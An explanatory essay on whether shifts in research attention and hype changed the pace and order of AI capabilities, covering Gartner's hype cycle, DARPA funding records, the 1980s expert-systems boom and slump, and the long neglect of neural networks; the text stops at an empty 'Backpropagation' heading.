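# How shifts in research attention and hype change which AI capabilities arrive, and when

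## How can research attention change the course of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what otherwise takes human intelligence, such as understanding speech, playing chess or proving theorems. Since the field began in the 1950s, money and researchers have moved in waves towards some approaches and away from others. An AI boom is a period when money and interest rise fast, and an AI winter is a period when both fall and stay low. These waves may have changed what AI can do and when, or they may have followed changes that had other causes. Forecasts of AI, and attempts to steer it, depend on which explanation is closer to the truth.

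A capability here is something an AI system can do at a stated level of performance, such as transcribing telephone calls with at most one wrong word in twenty. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run AI systems. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same compute yield better performance. Research effort is the total work that people put into AI research, measured in hours or money. The allocation of effort, or research attention, is how that total is divided among problems and approaches. Either can change without the other. For example, a country can move half its AI researchers from images to language without adding anyone.

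For much of AI's history, the largest such choice was between symbolic AI and neural networks. In symbolic AI, people write down facts and rules in logical form, and a program draws conclusions from them. A medical program, for example, might contain a rule linking a certain rash and fever to measles. A neural network instead consists of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has dominated AI since the 2010s. Symbolic AI requires logicians and long interviews with experts, while neural networks require statistics, data and fast computers, so a funder who staffed a laboratory for one did little to advance the other.

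### From expectations to capabilities

Attention can affect AI capabilities only through human decisions. When people expect an approach to produce results, they fund it. The money pays for jobs and draws students to the field. These researchers run experiments and write papers, some of which lead to systems that can do something new.

Expectations come first because people have little else to judge a young approach by. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) reviews research on this early stage across several technologies. In one study of the excitement over fuel cells, shared expectations gave investors, firms and researchers a common reference point, so people with quite different aims moved in the same direction. In another, two researchers catalogued several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, and found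 signs that hype rose and fell for all three fuels they followed. They also argue that expected performance drives early decisions more than current performance does, because there are still few ways to measure current performance. This is decent evidence that expectations coordinate people, but it comes from outside AI and doesn't show how much the coordination changed what the technologies could eventually do.

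Even willing funders need time, because governments budget by the year and grant panels meet on a schedule. Once the money arrives, it can buy computers fairly quickly, but the number of experienced researchers is more or less fixed in the short run, so a boom often starts by raising their salaries. New researchers have to come from neighbouring fields or from universities, where a doctorate takes roughly four to six years. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, a report by the consultancy Gartner, provide some indirect evidence of this delay. They estimate that object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, took 10 to 15 years to pass from research organisations into mainstream use, partly because of a lack of skills. That was a delay in adoption, but a research field that must train its own people faces a similar one.

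Researchers new to a field have to learn its methods, write software and gather data, and many of their experiments fail. Their choice of work depends partly on what their funders hope for. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) argues that AI hype (by which Thais means claims without empirical or rigorous theoretical support) rewards some research directions over others, because investors want novelty and quick returns. Private investment is large enough for this to matter. Thais cites a figure of around $93.5 billion for 2022, 18 times the 2013 level. The paper makes a stronger case about the incentives than about their results, and it does not measure how many researchers changed direction.

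The last step, from papers to a working capability, is slow because other people must reproduce a result, combine it with other results and try it at scale. The consultant Howard Fosdick (1992), in *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, gives an example of the whole chain. The trade press celebrated the operating system UNIX in the early 1980s, before it was fit for business computing. By the late 1980s vendors had improved its security and added the missing tools, and Fosdick credits the publicity with prompting this work. This is one observer's judgement about one product, and there is no way to test whether vendors would have made the same improvements without the publicity.

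If the delays add up to about ten years, a boom can end before the students it attracted have finished their training. A capability that arrives during an AI winter may exist because of people hired in the previous boom. Comparing each year's funding with that year's results could therefore hide a real effect or suggest a false one.

### Pace, order and survival

"Attention matters" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

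Research attention could change the course of AI in three ways. It could change the overall pace, with more total effort bringing capabilities in general forward and less pushing them back. Economists' growth models mostly address this effect, since they tend to treat research effort as a single quantity. Attention could also change the order in which capabilities arrive. If total effort stays the same, moving people from speech to robotics brings robots earlier and transcription later. Finally, attention could decide whether anyone pursues an approach at all. An approach with no researchers produces no results, and without results it attracts no researchers, so a promising idea could in principle remain unexplored for reasons unrelated to its merits.

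Research attention could change how fast AI advances while barely changing the order in which capabilities arrive. This would happen if one general method lay behind most capabilities, because an improvement made by people working on translation would then help with programming as well. The field has moved some way in this direction. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on "general-purpose AI", meaning models and systems that can each perform a wide variety of tasks. Conversely, if a shortage of chips held back the whole field, extra researchers would add little to its pace, but the choice of what to run on the chips would still determine which capabilities came first.

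The idea that research attention determines whether an approach survives is the most dramatic of the claims and the hardest to pin down, because someone may pick up in 2010 an approach that everyone dropped in 1980, in which case neglect only delayed it. A claim that neglect "killed" an approach therefore needs to specify a period.

### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Success draws researchers, students and money to a field, so a crowded field with good results may be crowded because of those results. This reverse causation makes it hard to tell how much research attention contributed to the progress.

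Suppose one group of researchers builds systems to read lips from video, and another builds systems to read damaged manuscripts. Both fields have the same compute every year. Each starts with 100 researchers and a system that scores 40 per cent on its benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Five years later, lip-reading has 1,000 researchers and a system that scores 80 per cent, while manuscript-reading still has 100 researchers and a system that scores 50 per cent.

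The two fields had equal compute but different scores, so compute alone did not determine the outcome. A field may also make some progress without growing. But these results don't establish that ten times the staff produces four times the gain. Video may be more plentiful than damaged manuscripts, and ten points on one benchmark may be harder to gain than forty on the other. The manuscript group may have gained its ten points by borrowing a method from the lip-readers, in which case the large field helped the small one and the gap between them understates what the extra staff achieved. And 1,000 people sharing a fixed amount of compute have a tenth as much each as 100 people do, so we can learn little from the comparison about what the larger group could have done with compute in proportion to its size.

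The end points are also compatible with very different histories of the lip-reading field:

| Year | Researchers, if people came first | Score (%) | Researchers, if the result came first | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 1 | 600 | 43 | 100 | 45 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 51 | 100 | 70 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 61 | 500 | 74 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 71 | 900 | 77 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 80 |

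In the scenario where the result came first, lip-reading gained 30 of its 40 points while it had as many researchers as manuscript-reading. The researchers who joined afterwards added the other 10. Someone who compared only years 0 and 5 would credit them with all 40.

Yearly data would expose that mistake, but they would not prove that staff caused the gains in the other history. Perhaps cheap high-speed cameras were about to make lip-reading easier, and 900 people moved because they expected this. Researchers act on what they expect, as the work on fuel cells and biofuels suggests, so attention can precede progress without causing it. We need a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if only the staff numbers had been different. Outside a controlled trial, the nearest substitute is a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one factor for unrelated reasons. If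 a university closed its manuscript institute to save rent and the staff moved to lip-reading, a later jump in lip-reading scores would be much better evidence, though still a single case.

In real AI development, the effect of research attention is harder to isolate because compute also changes. Bengio and colleagues describe developers who train larger models, let models use more compute while working out an answer, and refine them with new techniques after the initial training. These companies have also announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. The same hopes for AI drive spending on chips, data and people, which all increase at about the same time.

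Even within a single paper, it can be hard to tell what caused an improvement. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that researchers too often proposed several changes to a system at once without removing them one by one to see which had helped. They cited a re-examination of published improvements in language modelling. The original papers had credited new network designs, but the gains came from better tuning, meaning more careful choice of the settings that researchers fix before training. With equal tuning, a design hardly altered since 1997 performed best. Since specialists can misread the source of a gain in their own experiments, a historian who tries to divide a decade of progress between people, ideas and machines should expect wide margins of error.

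### The hype cycle

The best-known description of how attention moves is the hype cycle, in which expectations rise beyond results, disappointment follows, and sometimes there is a recovery. It grew out of Fosdick's 1992 article, which drew one curve for a technology's publicity and another for its usefulness to companies, with publicity peaking well before usefulness. Fosdick admitted that the article could not verify this pattern quantitatively, and supported it with cases such as expert systems. The press of the mid-1980s expected these rule-based programs to transform business computing, but they ended up as a useful niche tool. According to David Gerard, a critic of the model, the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted the graph for a 1995 report.

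Gartner's version is a single line that climbs from a "technology trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rises up a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Linden and Fenn explain that media speculation drives the first part of the line, while performance and adoption mainly drive the second, so the line's meaning changes about halfway along. They also argued that most technologies follow this pattern because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology".

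That claim is testable in principle, but Gartner's method makes it hard to test. Its analysts place each technology by consensus, and in the early phases they rely more on the level of hype than on maturity. The timing is also loose. Linden and Fenn allow two to four years for a fast technology and one or two decades for a slow one; Gartner's Mark Raskino later gave The Irish Times a range of 10 to 30 years, in *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. There are also special categories for technologies that don't fit the usual pattern, including "phoenix" technologies, which repeatedly move between enthusiasm and disillusionment. Artificial intelligence was one of the 2003 examples. A model this flexible can fit nearly any history after the fact, which makes it poorly suited to forecasting.

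People who checked found that the full hype cycle is uncommon. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts and concluded that the median technology does not follow the curve (quoted by Gerard). He suspects that it seems to because people remember the technologies that survived. Speech recognition looked nearly mature on the 1995 chart but took decades longer. Mullany also found that some technologies make progress when nobody is paying attention, according to the summary in *Worth Reading* (2020), and this finding is more relevant to the study of attention. In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Dedehayir and Steinert searched Gartner's own databases for hype cycles and reported inconsistencies. They proposed keeping the idea of hype but fitting it into older models of how technologies develop.

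*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) extended Mullany's exercise and found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement to despondency to wide use. Some, such as cloud computing, rose without a bust. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, an estimated six in ten never rose again. These figures are rough because they rely on Gartner's placements, and technologies sometimes vanish from the chart between editions without explanation. Still, they cast doubt on the belief that a slump is a stage on the way to success.

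Gartner placed generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, at the peak of its Hype Cycle in 2023 (iTnews, *Generative AI hits peak of inflated expectations on Gartner Hype Cycle*) and had it sliding into the trough by August 2024 (Price, 2024, *Generative AI Is Sliding Into the ‘Trough of Disillusionment’*). Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez (2026) compared Gartner's placement with public indicators in *Unveiling the Generative AI boom*, a study they call exploratory. Venture capital for generative AI kept growing, according to *Has the AI hype peaked?*, a summary from Esade, the business school where Lopez-Lopez works. Web traffic dipped in 2023 and recovered, and the researchers suspect that university holidays explain the dip. Media coverage rose and fell, but they found nothing like a bust.

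Their indicators mostly measure attention, so they can show that investors were still interested, but not whether that interest was deserved. Gartner still publishes the curve and focuses on customers. The October 2026 edition (Gartner, 2026) reports that 17 per cent of organisations have deployed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and predicts that companies will cancel more than 40 per cent of such projects by the end of 2027. A company can cancel a project because it costs too much, even while the capability behind it keeps improving in the laboratory. Buyers' mood is therefore a weak guide to research effort, which has to be measured directly by counting grants, staff and students.

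## What do records of money and people show about past booms and winters?

Nobody kept a continuous count of AI researchers or AI spending between the 1960s and 2012, so historians have to work from partial records: the budgets of one American defence agency, the membership of one society, attendance at conferences, and how often the words "artificial intelligence" appeared in print. These measures mostly rose together in the early 1980s but not in the 1970s, and historians disagree about whether the 1970s had an AI winter.

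### What the records count

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) funds research for the US Department of Defense. It opened a computing office in 1962 and supplied most of the country's AI funding from then until the 1990s, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of public support for computing. Figures for its AI spending in the 1960s are estimated shares of larger projects, because the agency drew up a formal AI programme with its own budget line only after Lawrence Roberts took over the computing office in 1969. Project MAC, for example, a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives.

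The society is SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American body for computer scientists. Its membership figures include everyone who chose to join, regardless of their job or who paid them. Conference attendance is a similar measure, but in a boom it also includes salespeople and recruiters.

Word counts measure how much people talk about a subject. Google's Ngram Viewer shows how often a phrase appears in a large collection of English texts, mostly books. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports the share of news articles that mentioned AI in each year from 1986 to 2016.

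Counts of research papers would be more useful than any of these, but the available counts for this period are poor. *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (2021), a history of computer science publishing, explains that even the best database, dblp, covers only venues with reliable records, so it misses many early conferences. A rise in its totals could partly reflect better cataloguing.

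### The shocks of the 1960s and 1970s

*A brief history of AI* (2021) gives the usual account of the first AI winter. In this account, researchers and the press promised too much, critical reports followed, the American and British governments cut their support, and the winter lasted until the 1980s. The historian Thomas Haigh rejects this account in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM. The two mostly agree on the events but differ on how far the damage spread.

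Machine translation was the first area to suffer. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee sponsored by the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, issued a damning report on the field's progress, and American funding for it largely ended.

Congress then passed an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that limited the basic research the Department of Defense could fund to work of "direct and apparent" use to the military. The National Research Council dates the amendment to November 1969, whereas Haigh places the restriction on ARPA in 1973. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, adds that Congress repealed the amendment after a year but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. The pressure on basic research therefore probably began several years before the supposed start of the winter.

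In 1973, the mathematician Sir James Lighthill reported on AI to Britain's Science Research Council. Haigh writes that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of research on the brain, but opposed funding a science of machine intelligence that would unite the two.

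The report's effect in America is less clear. The National Research Council says the report and an American review that followed moved DARPA money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in particular. But the council also quotes Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, as saying that the report "didn't affect this country".

George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, had a more direct influence. He asked every project for milestones and measures of success, and he thought AI researchers expected to be funded without questions. Roland and Shiman report that at the start of the 1970s the computing office spent about 60 per cent of its money on basic research and 40 per cent on applied research. Under Heilmeier the split roughly reversed, while the office's total budget stagnated. DARPA's overall funding, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily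 from 1970 to 1976.

### Did the field shrink in the 1970s?

Haigh argues that these shocks hit a few elite laboratories rather than the whole field. ARPA had given its large contracts, without formal competition, to a handful of places, mainly MIT and Stanford and later Carnegie Mellon. When the terms became harsher, the people who suffered were also those most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so their experience came to be treated as the history of the discipline.

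Haigh used SIGART's membership as evidence. The group had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst five years of the winter, it had 3,500. Membership grew by about 23 per cent a year over that period, compared with about 19 per cent a year between 1969 and 1973, so it shows no sign of a shock. Mentions of artificial intelligence in books also rose steadily through the 1970s. They stalled only in the mid-1960s, which the usual account treats as a golden age.

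Growth in SIGART's membership doesn't show that funding grew, though, because joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory. SIGART's own bulletin described part of the AI community as a "diffuse set" of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Computing as a whole was also expanding. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's next column in the series, reports that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 a decade later. This expansion must explain some of SIGART's growth, but it can't explain all of it, because the ACM's total membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

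The budget figures support a milder version of the usual account. DARPA's computing budget stayed flat in dollars while prices rose, and basic research took a smaller share of it. Yet the National Research Council found that DARPA funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not "diminish much", though DARPA did demand more interim reports and tangible results. Because the budget was flat while the research community grew, there was also less money per researcher, which may be why established professors remembered a winter even though many newcomers were joining the field.

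On balance, Haigh seems right about people, and the usual account seems right about money for certain topics and places. The 1970s are therefore poor evidence that a fall in total effort slows AI, because total effort, at least in people, probably didn't fall. The decade is better evidence about the effects of moving effort from one topic to another. Peter Hart, one of SRI's robotics researchers, moved into expert systems after ARPA money for the institute's robot ran out, and in 1983 he co-founded a company to sell them. One career proves little, but moves like his would bring expert systems sooner and delay robots.

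### The boom of the 1980s

The next boom centred on expert systems, a commercial form of symbolic AI. Knowledge engineers interviewed an expert, drafted rules from the answers and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules that led to it, consulted the expert again and corrected the rules. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote the method, argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

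The best-known commercial example, XCON, began with 480 rules and turned orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into plans for building them. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it over $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied, and *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) gives a typical estimate of about $1 billion invested in 1985 alone.

Governments then put in money, largely out of fear of Japan. One aim of the Japanese Fifth Generation project was to let people use computers in natural language. Feigenbaum campaigned for a national programme in response, warning that Japan could overtake America in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain launched the Alvey project and Europe launched ESPRIT. In 1983 DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme, with plans to spend $1 billion over ten years on machine intelligence and the hardware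 to run it. Its test applications included a self-driving army vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots.

The National Research Council published totals for federal AI spending from 1984 to 1988, with and without the Strategic Computing programme. The Strategic Computing column below is the difference between the two.

| Year | Basic research ($m) | Other applied research ($m) | Strategic Computing ($m) | Total ($m) |
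|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 12.5 | 49.0 | 105.6 |
| 1985 | 63.1 | 31.0 | 63.0 | 157.1 |
| 1986 | 81.5 | 54.5 | 116.0 | 252.0 |
| 1987 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 92.0 | 257.0 |
| 1988 | 86.0 | 73.0 | 115.0 | 274.0 |

Spending rose about two and a half times in four years. The increase is certain, but its size depends on what one counts as AI. The $116 million for 1986 equals the entire allocation that Roland and Shiman give for Strategic Computing in that year, and the programme also paid for parallel computers and microchips. Its AI research line received only $19.8 million, though further AI work was counted under applications. The sources also differ for other years, by as much as $17 million in 1988.

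Cyc, the most ambitious project of the decade, tried to give computers common sense. Doug Lenat began it at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an industrial consortium formed to counter Japan, and estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million, but those figures look too large for Cyc and may describe the whole consortium. Four hundred people working from 1983 until Cyc left the consortium in 1994 would have supplied about 4,400 person-years, more than twice Lenat's estimate.

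Part of the new money went into salaries, as often happens early in a boom. A few months of AI experience could get someone a well-paid job.

### The slump

Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, according to *Between the Booms*, a later column by Haigh. The share of news articles mentioning AI began to fall around 1987, but federal spending was still rising in 1988. Enthusiasm began to fall about two years before federal spending did, which is a reason not to treat budgets as the first cause of a winter.

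The combined budget of DARPA's two computing offices fell from $244.5 million to $169.4 million between January and July 1986, mainly for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress had ordered cuts to defence research, and in December 1985 President Reagan signed a law requiring automatic cuts to reduce the deficit. This is the closest these records come to a natural experiment, but it isn't a clean one, because DARPA's acting director already doubted the value of the Strategic Computing programme and was withholding some of its money.

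The results did not match the size of the cuts. The budget for computer architecture fell by more than a third, from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, yet Roland and Shiman describe dramatic progress in parallel machines. The AI research budget fell by only about 8 per cent, but its general-purpose expert systems disappointed. However, the manager of the architecture programme had protected the prototypes, cutting their funding by less than 4 per cent and finding outside money for some of them. He took most of the savings from software and development tools. Some insiders blamed the cuts for the programme's failure to achieve more, and several applications never got the parallel computers their designers had counted on.

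DARPA then deliberately cut its AI funding. Jacob Schwartz, who took charge of the agency's computing office in late 1987, believed that DARPA should back technologies that were already advancing. He told researchers at Carnegie Mellon that he saw no new ideas in three years of their work. Annual funding for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989. Schwartz cut funding for expert systems and ended the self-driving army vehicle project, but he gave more to speech recognition and started a new funding line for models based on the brain.

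DARPA's budget alone is a misleading measure of federal funding for basic AI research. Its spending on that research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988, but civilian agencies increased theirs from $26.5 million to $35 million, so the federal total hardly changed. DARPA's information sciences budget, which paid for some of its basic AI research, later fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

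The expert-systems industry collapsed. The programs failed on cases slightly outside their rules, and they needed staff to keep those rules up to date. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems, which was more than most companies could afford. The market for specialised AI workstations also collapsed, because general-purpose machines from firms such as Sun became good enough at a much lower price.

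At a meeting of the industry's founders, recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Brad Allen of Inference recalled that the company was taking in a million dollars a month soon after its product shipped. Allen said most of this came from early adopters, and that federal money had given the first companies a distorted idea of demand. Other founders blamed poor managers or tools that customers found too hard to use. Founders' explanations of their own companies' failures may be unreliable, especially thirty years later, but Allen's account fits the order of events, in which government-backed customers tried the technology once and too few ordinary buyers replaced them.

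The slump was long by every measure of attention, though the measures disagree about when it ended:

- The share of news articles mentioning AI reached its low in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009.
- Conference attendance bottomed out around 1999 and recovered fully in the early 2010s.
- In books, references to AI had fallen to less than a third of their peak by 2010, and were still falling.

The slump was not worldwide either. Haigh cites research by Youjung Shin showing that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Conference attendance and English-language books would barely reflect that growth. One country doesn't disprove the slump, but it suggests that disappointment with AI was partly local, tied to American and British programmes and companies, and did not simply reflect what the methods could do.

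### Work under other names

In 1984, at the height of the boom, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the big programmes failed, the start-ups folded, and everybody "hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Much of this happened. When researchers rename their projects, the amount of work called AI can fall more than the work itself.

Rule-based software is the clearest case of a technique that customers kept using after the boom in expert-system companies collapsed. In the 1990s vendors sold the same basic idea as "business logic" or "business rules". Paul Harmon, who had edited a newsletter on the industry, told the Computer History Museum meeting that the business-rules vendors were all former expert-system companies and that Wells Fargo once had a team of 300 working on such rules. Database companies such as Oracle built rule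 processing into their products. The National Research Council cites a 1997 review that put the North American market for expert systems at about $250 million, with more than 12,000 stand-alone systems in use.

Researchers also changed what they called their work. Senator lists "decision support" and "optimization" among the terms that applicants used in their proposals instead of "AI". A 1989 DARPA plan for the second phase of Strategic Computing moved machine intelligence under the heading of software. People who worked on neural networks generally called their work machine learning or pattern recognition, partly because researchers in symbolic AI dominated the established AI societies. When the chair of the main European AI conference tried to recruit machine-learning specialists to its programme committee in 2011, few were interested.

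Changes in what AI work is called distort word counts most, because word counts track only names. Attendance figures can mislead when people move to specialised meetings. In the 1980s two general conferences dominated, but by the early 2010s the AI community was spread over about a dozen. The main neural-network conference, founded in 1987, grew much larger than the main American AI conference. Budget figures can mislead when an agency files AI under its applications. For example, DARPA's Intelligent Systems and Software programme received about $60 million in 1995, but that sum also covered ordinary software.

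Searching the titles of papers is also unreliable. Senator found that 23 papers at the main American AI conference in 1982 described applications, but only four of them had "expert" in the title. While the other series fell, the number of AI-related patents issued each year in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, although looser rules on patenting algorithms account for some of the increase.

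Labels can also exaggerate a boom. Haigh notes that in the 1980s people used "expert system" for anything that automated a complex process with coded rules. If people count marginal work as AI in good times but not in bad times, the recorded swings will be larger than the real ones. Some booms are missing from charts of AI's history. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) examined 16 earlier charts and found that none showed a boom in software agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) or in the Semantic Web (an effort to make web pages meaningful to machines). It argues that AI's history is better described as many overlapping hype cycles than as one.

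### How long did the effects take?

Strategic Computing provides a rough estimate of how long funding takes to produce trained researchers. DARPA announced the programme in October 1983, but some of its vision researchers did not receive contracts until August 1985 or later. By autumn 1988, the agency estimated that it had helped to produce 100 doctorates and 120 master's degrees in computer science. The first substantial group of graduates therefore came about five years after the announcement. They entered the job market after attendance had peaked and while Schwartz was cutting AI funding.

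The path from research to products was longer. In 1965, Feigenbaum and colleagues began DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and they took almost ten years to develop it. From 1972 to 1980, a Stanford team built its successor, MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections. The commercial boom came shortly afterwards, some 15 years after the first grants, and researchers did much of the decisive work during the supposed first winter. Continuous dictation took even longer. It reached personal computers in 1997, more than 20 years after the Carnegie Mellon research behind it.

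The lag from money to papers can't be estimated with any confidence, because contracts overlapped and the publication records have gaps.

*NLP Meets the World* (2025) recounts that the computer scientist James Hendler named the drop in American government funding in the 1970s as one of three conditions that led to the winter of the 1980s. A lag that long is plausible. But SIGART's growth makes a simple shortage of people unlikely, and federal money rose steeply before the slump. If the earlier cuts did harm, it was probably by shifting researchers from basic to applied work, leaving fewer new ideas to turn to when expert systems disappointed.

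### What stalled and what improved

Most of the projects that stalled needed broad knowledge or had to work reliably outside controlled conditions. Cyc never became able to learn everything else by reading, although its successor company has accumulated 30 million rules. DARPA's assistant for pilots did well in a 1988 demonstration, but the agency then demanded a deployable product, and an air force scientist on the project judged the final 1992 version a failure. The self-driving army vehicle project ended, but a related Carnegie Mellon project received more money and laid groundwork for later vehicles.

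Other capabilities kept improving. Speech recognition advanced with support from DARPA and industry. By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in much of language processing. A logistics program helped the US military move troops and supplies in the Gulf War of 1990–91. According to an AI association, a former ARPA director believed that this use alone had justified the agency's entire investment in AI. Bell Labs used neural networks to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 its technology was in commercial cheque-reading machines.

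These capabilities had plenty of research attention as they improved, but they lacked publicity. IBM and Bell Labs were paying for teams that did not need the AI label, and DARPA had increased its speech budget. Schwartz raised that budget because speech research was already doing well, so the extra money cannot explain all the progress. Cyc had a patient sponsor for more than a decade and still fell short of its goal, so steady effort was not enough to make a capability arrive.

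## Were neural networks held back by neglect or by weak computers?

From the late 1960s until 2012, most AI researchers ignored neural networks or treated them as a minor technique. Neural networks now underlie nearly all leading AI systems, so this neglect looks like the field's worst mistake in choosing what to work on. If more researchers could have produced the same systems in the 1980s, a lack of attention can set a field back by decades. But the neglect did little harm if computers were too slow until about 2010.

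### The perceptron and its limits

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the best-known early neural network, the Mark I Perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. A crude camera with 400 pixels sent signals through 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs, according to Haigh's column on the AI winter for Communications of the ACM. During training, electric motors adjusted the weights by turning dials whenever the machine gave a wrong answer. Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights could do a task, this procedure would find such a setting after a finite number of corrections.

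For some very simple tasks, no such setting exists. Each output unit adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. With two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the unit fires only when both inputs are on, which is the logical function "and". But no weights will produce "exclusive or", which requires the unit to fire when exactly one input is on. The unit must stay silent when both inputs are off, so the threshold can't be below zero. Each input alone must push the total above the threshold. Together they then push it above twice the threshold, so the unit fires when it should stay silent. Adding a "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem, because it can detect when both inputs are on and send the output unit a strong negative signal.

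Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved much more general results in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, about machines with a single layer of adjustable weights on top of fixed detectors, each covering a set of points in an image. Such a machine can't tell whether the number of black points is odd or even unless at least one detector covers every point. It can't tell whether a figure is in one piece unless it has detectors that cover more points as the image grows. These theorems still hold, but they don't apply to networks with several adjustable layers. Minsky and Papert offered only their judgement that extending the perceptron to such networks would prove "sterile".

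### Why researchers left

Olazaran interviewed many of those involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) and found that the field was in trouble well before 1969, when Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, the book often said to have killed it. A 1961 review article had already used exclusive-or to illustrate the weakness of single-layer networks, and explained that nobody had a general method for training the layers between input and output. Rosenblatt included this training problem in his 1962 list of fifteen unsolved problems.

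Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford worked on the problem for several years. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 he switched to adaptive antennas and filters, where the group's learning rule for single-layer networks worked very well. Engineers later used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines. So some of the fall in attention was a sensible response to a technical failure, and it came a few years before Minsky and Papert published.

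Olazaran's own interpretation gives much more weight to persuasion and power. Following other sociologists of science, he holds that researchers can always reinterpret evidence, so evidence alone never ends a controversy. On this view, the winning side's technical superiority results from the settlement and cannot have caused it. In a later article, he attributes the "official" reading of the 1969 book, that neural networks were a dead end, to the rise of symbolic AI and its control over resources.

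The distribution of money supports this. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) reports that groups at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 per cent of the AI funding from ARPA and the US Air Force from 1964 to 1974. These groups also had privileged access to the few large computers. Rosenblatt, the most prominent advocate of neural networks, died in 1971. But Olazaran's interview with Widrow counts against the stronger claim, since Widrow believed in neural networks and left because he couldn't make them work. The power of the symbolic camp explains why so few people returned in the 1970s better than it explains why they left.

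Students of that period had little chance to learn about neural networks. Haigh reports that Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook, the most widely adopted early textbook, never mentioned them. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had succeeded. The approach survived mainly in engineering and psychology departments.

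### What citations show

Cardon and colleagues also tried to measure how attention moved between neural networks and symbolic AI. They searched a database of academic papers and found 106,278 publications on neural networks, using terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning", and 65,522 on symbolic AI, using terms such as "expert system" and "theorem prover". They compared the number of cited works in each group from 1935 to 2005. Neural networks led in the early years, symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks were clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s. In a separate map of the 100 authors whom AI papers cited most, the two camps formed distinct clusters.

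The first change of lead fits Olazaran's history, since it also came before the 1969 book. The second is puzzling because Yann LeCun, who worked on neural networks throughout this period, says machine-learning researchers lost interest in them in the mid-1990s, just when neural networks took the lead in citations.

The method may explain the conflict. The timeline begins decades before the word "perceptron" existed, so it seems to place older works by their date and count how later papers cite them. Cardon and colleagues collected their papers in February 2018, during the deep-learning boom, and authors in a boom cite their own predecessors. The lead of neural networks in the 1990s could therefore be partly hindsight. Their share of citations would also have risen simply because expert systems were collapsing. The citations are decent evidence that symbolic AI dominated for about 25 years,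 but poor evidence of when neural networks recovered.

### Backpropagation

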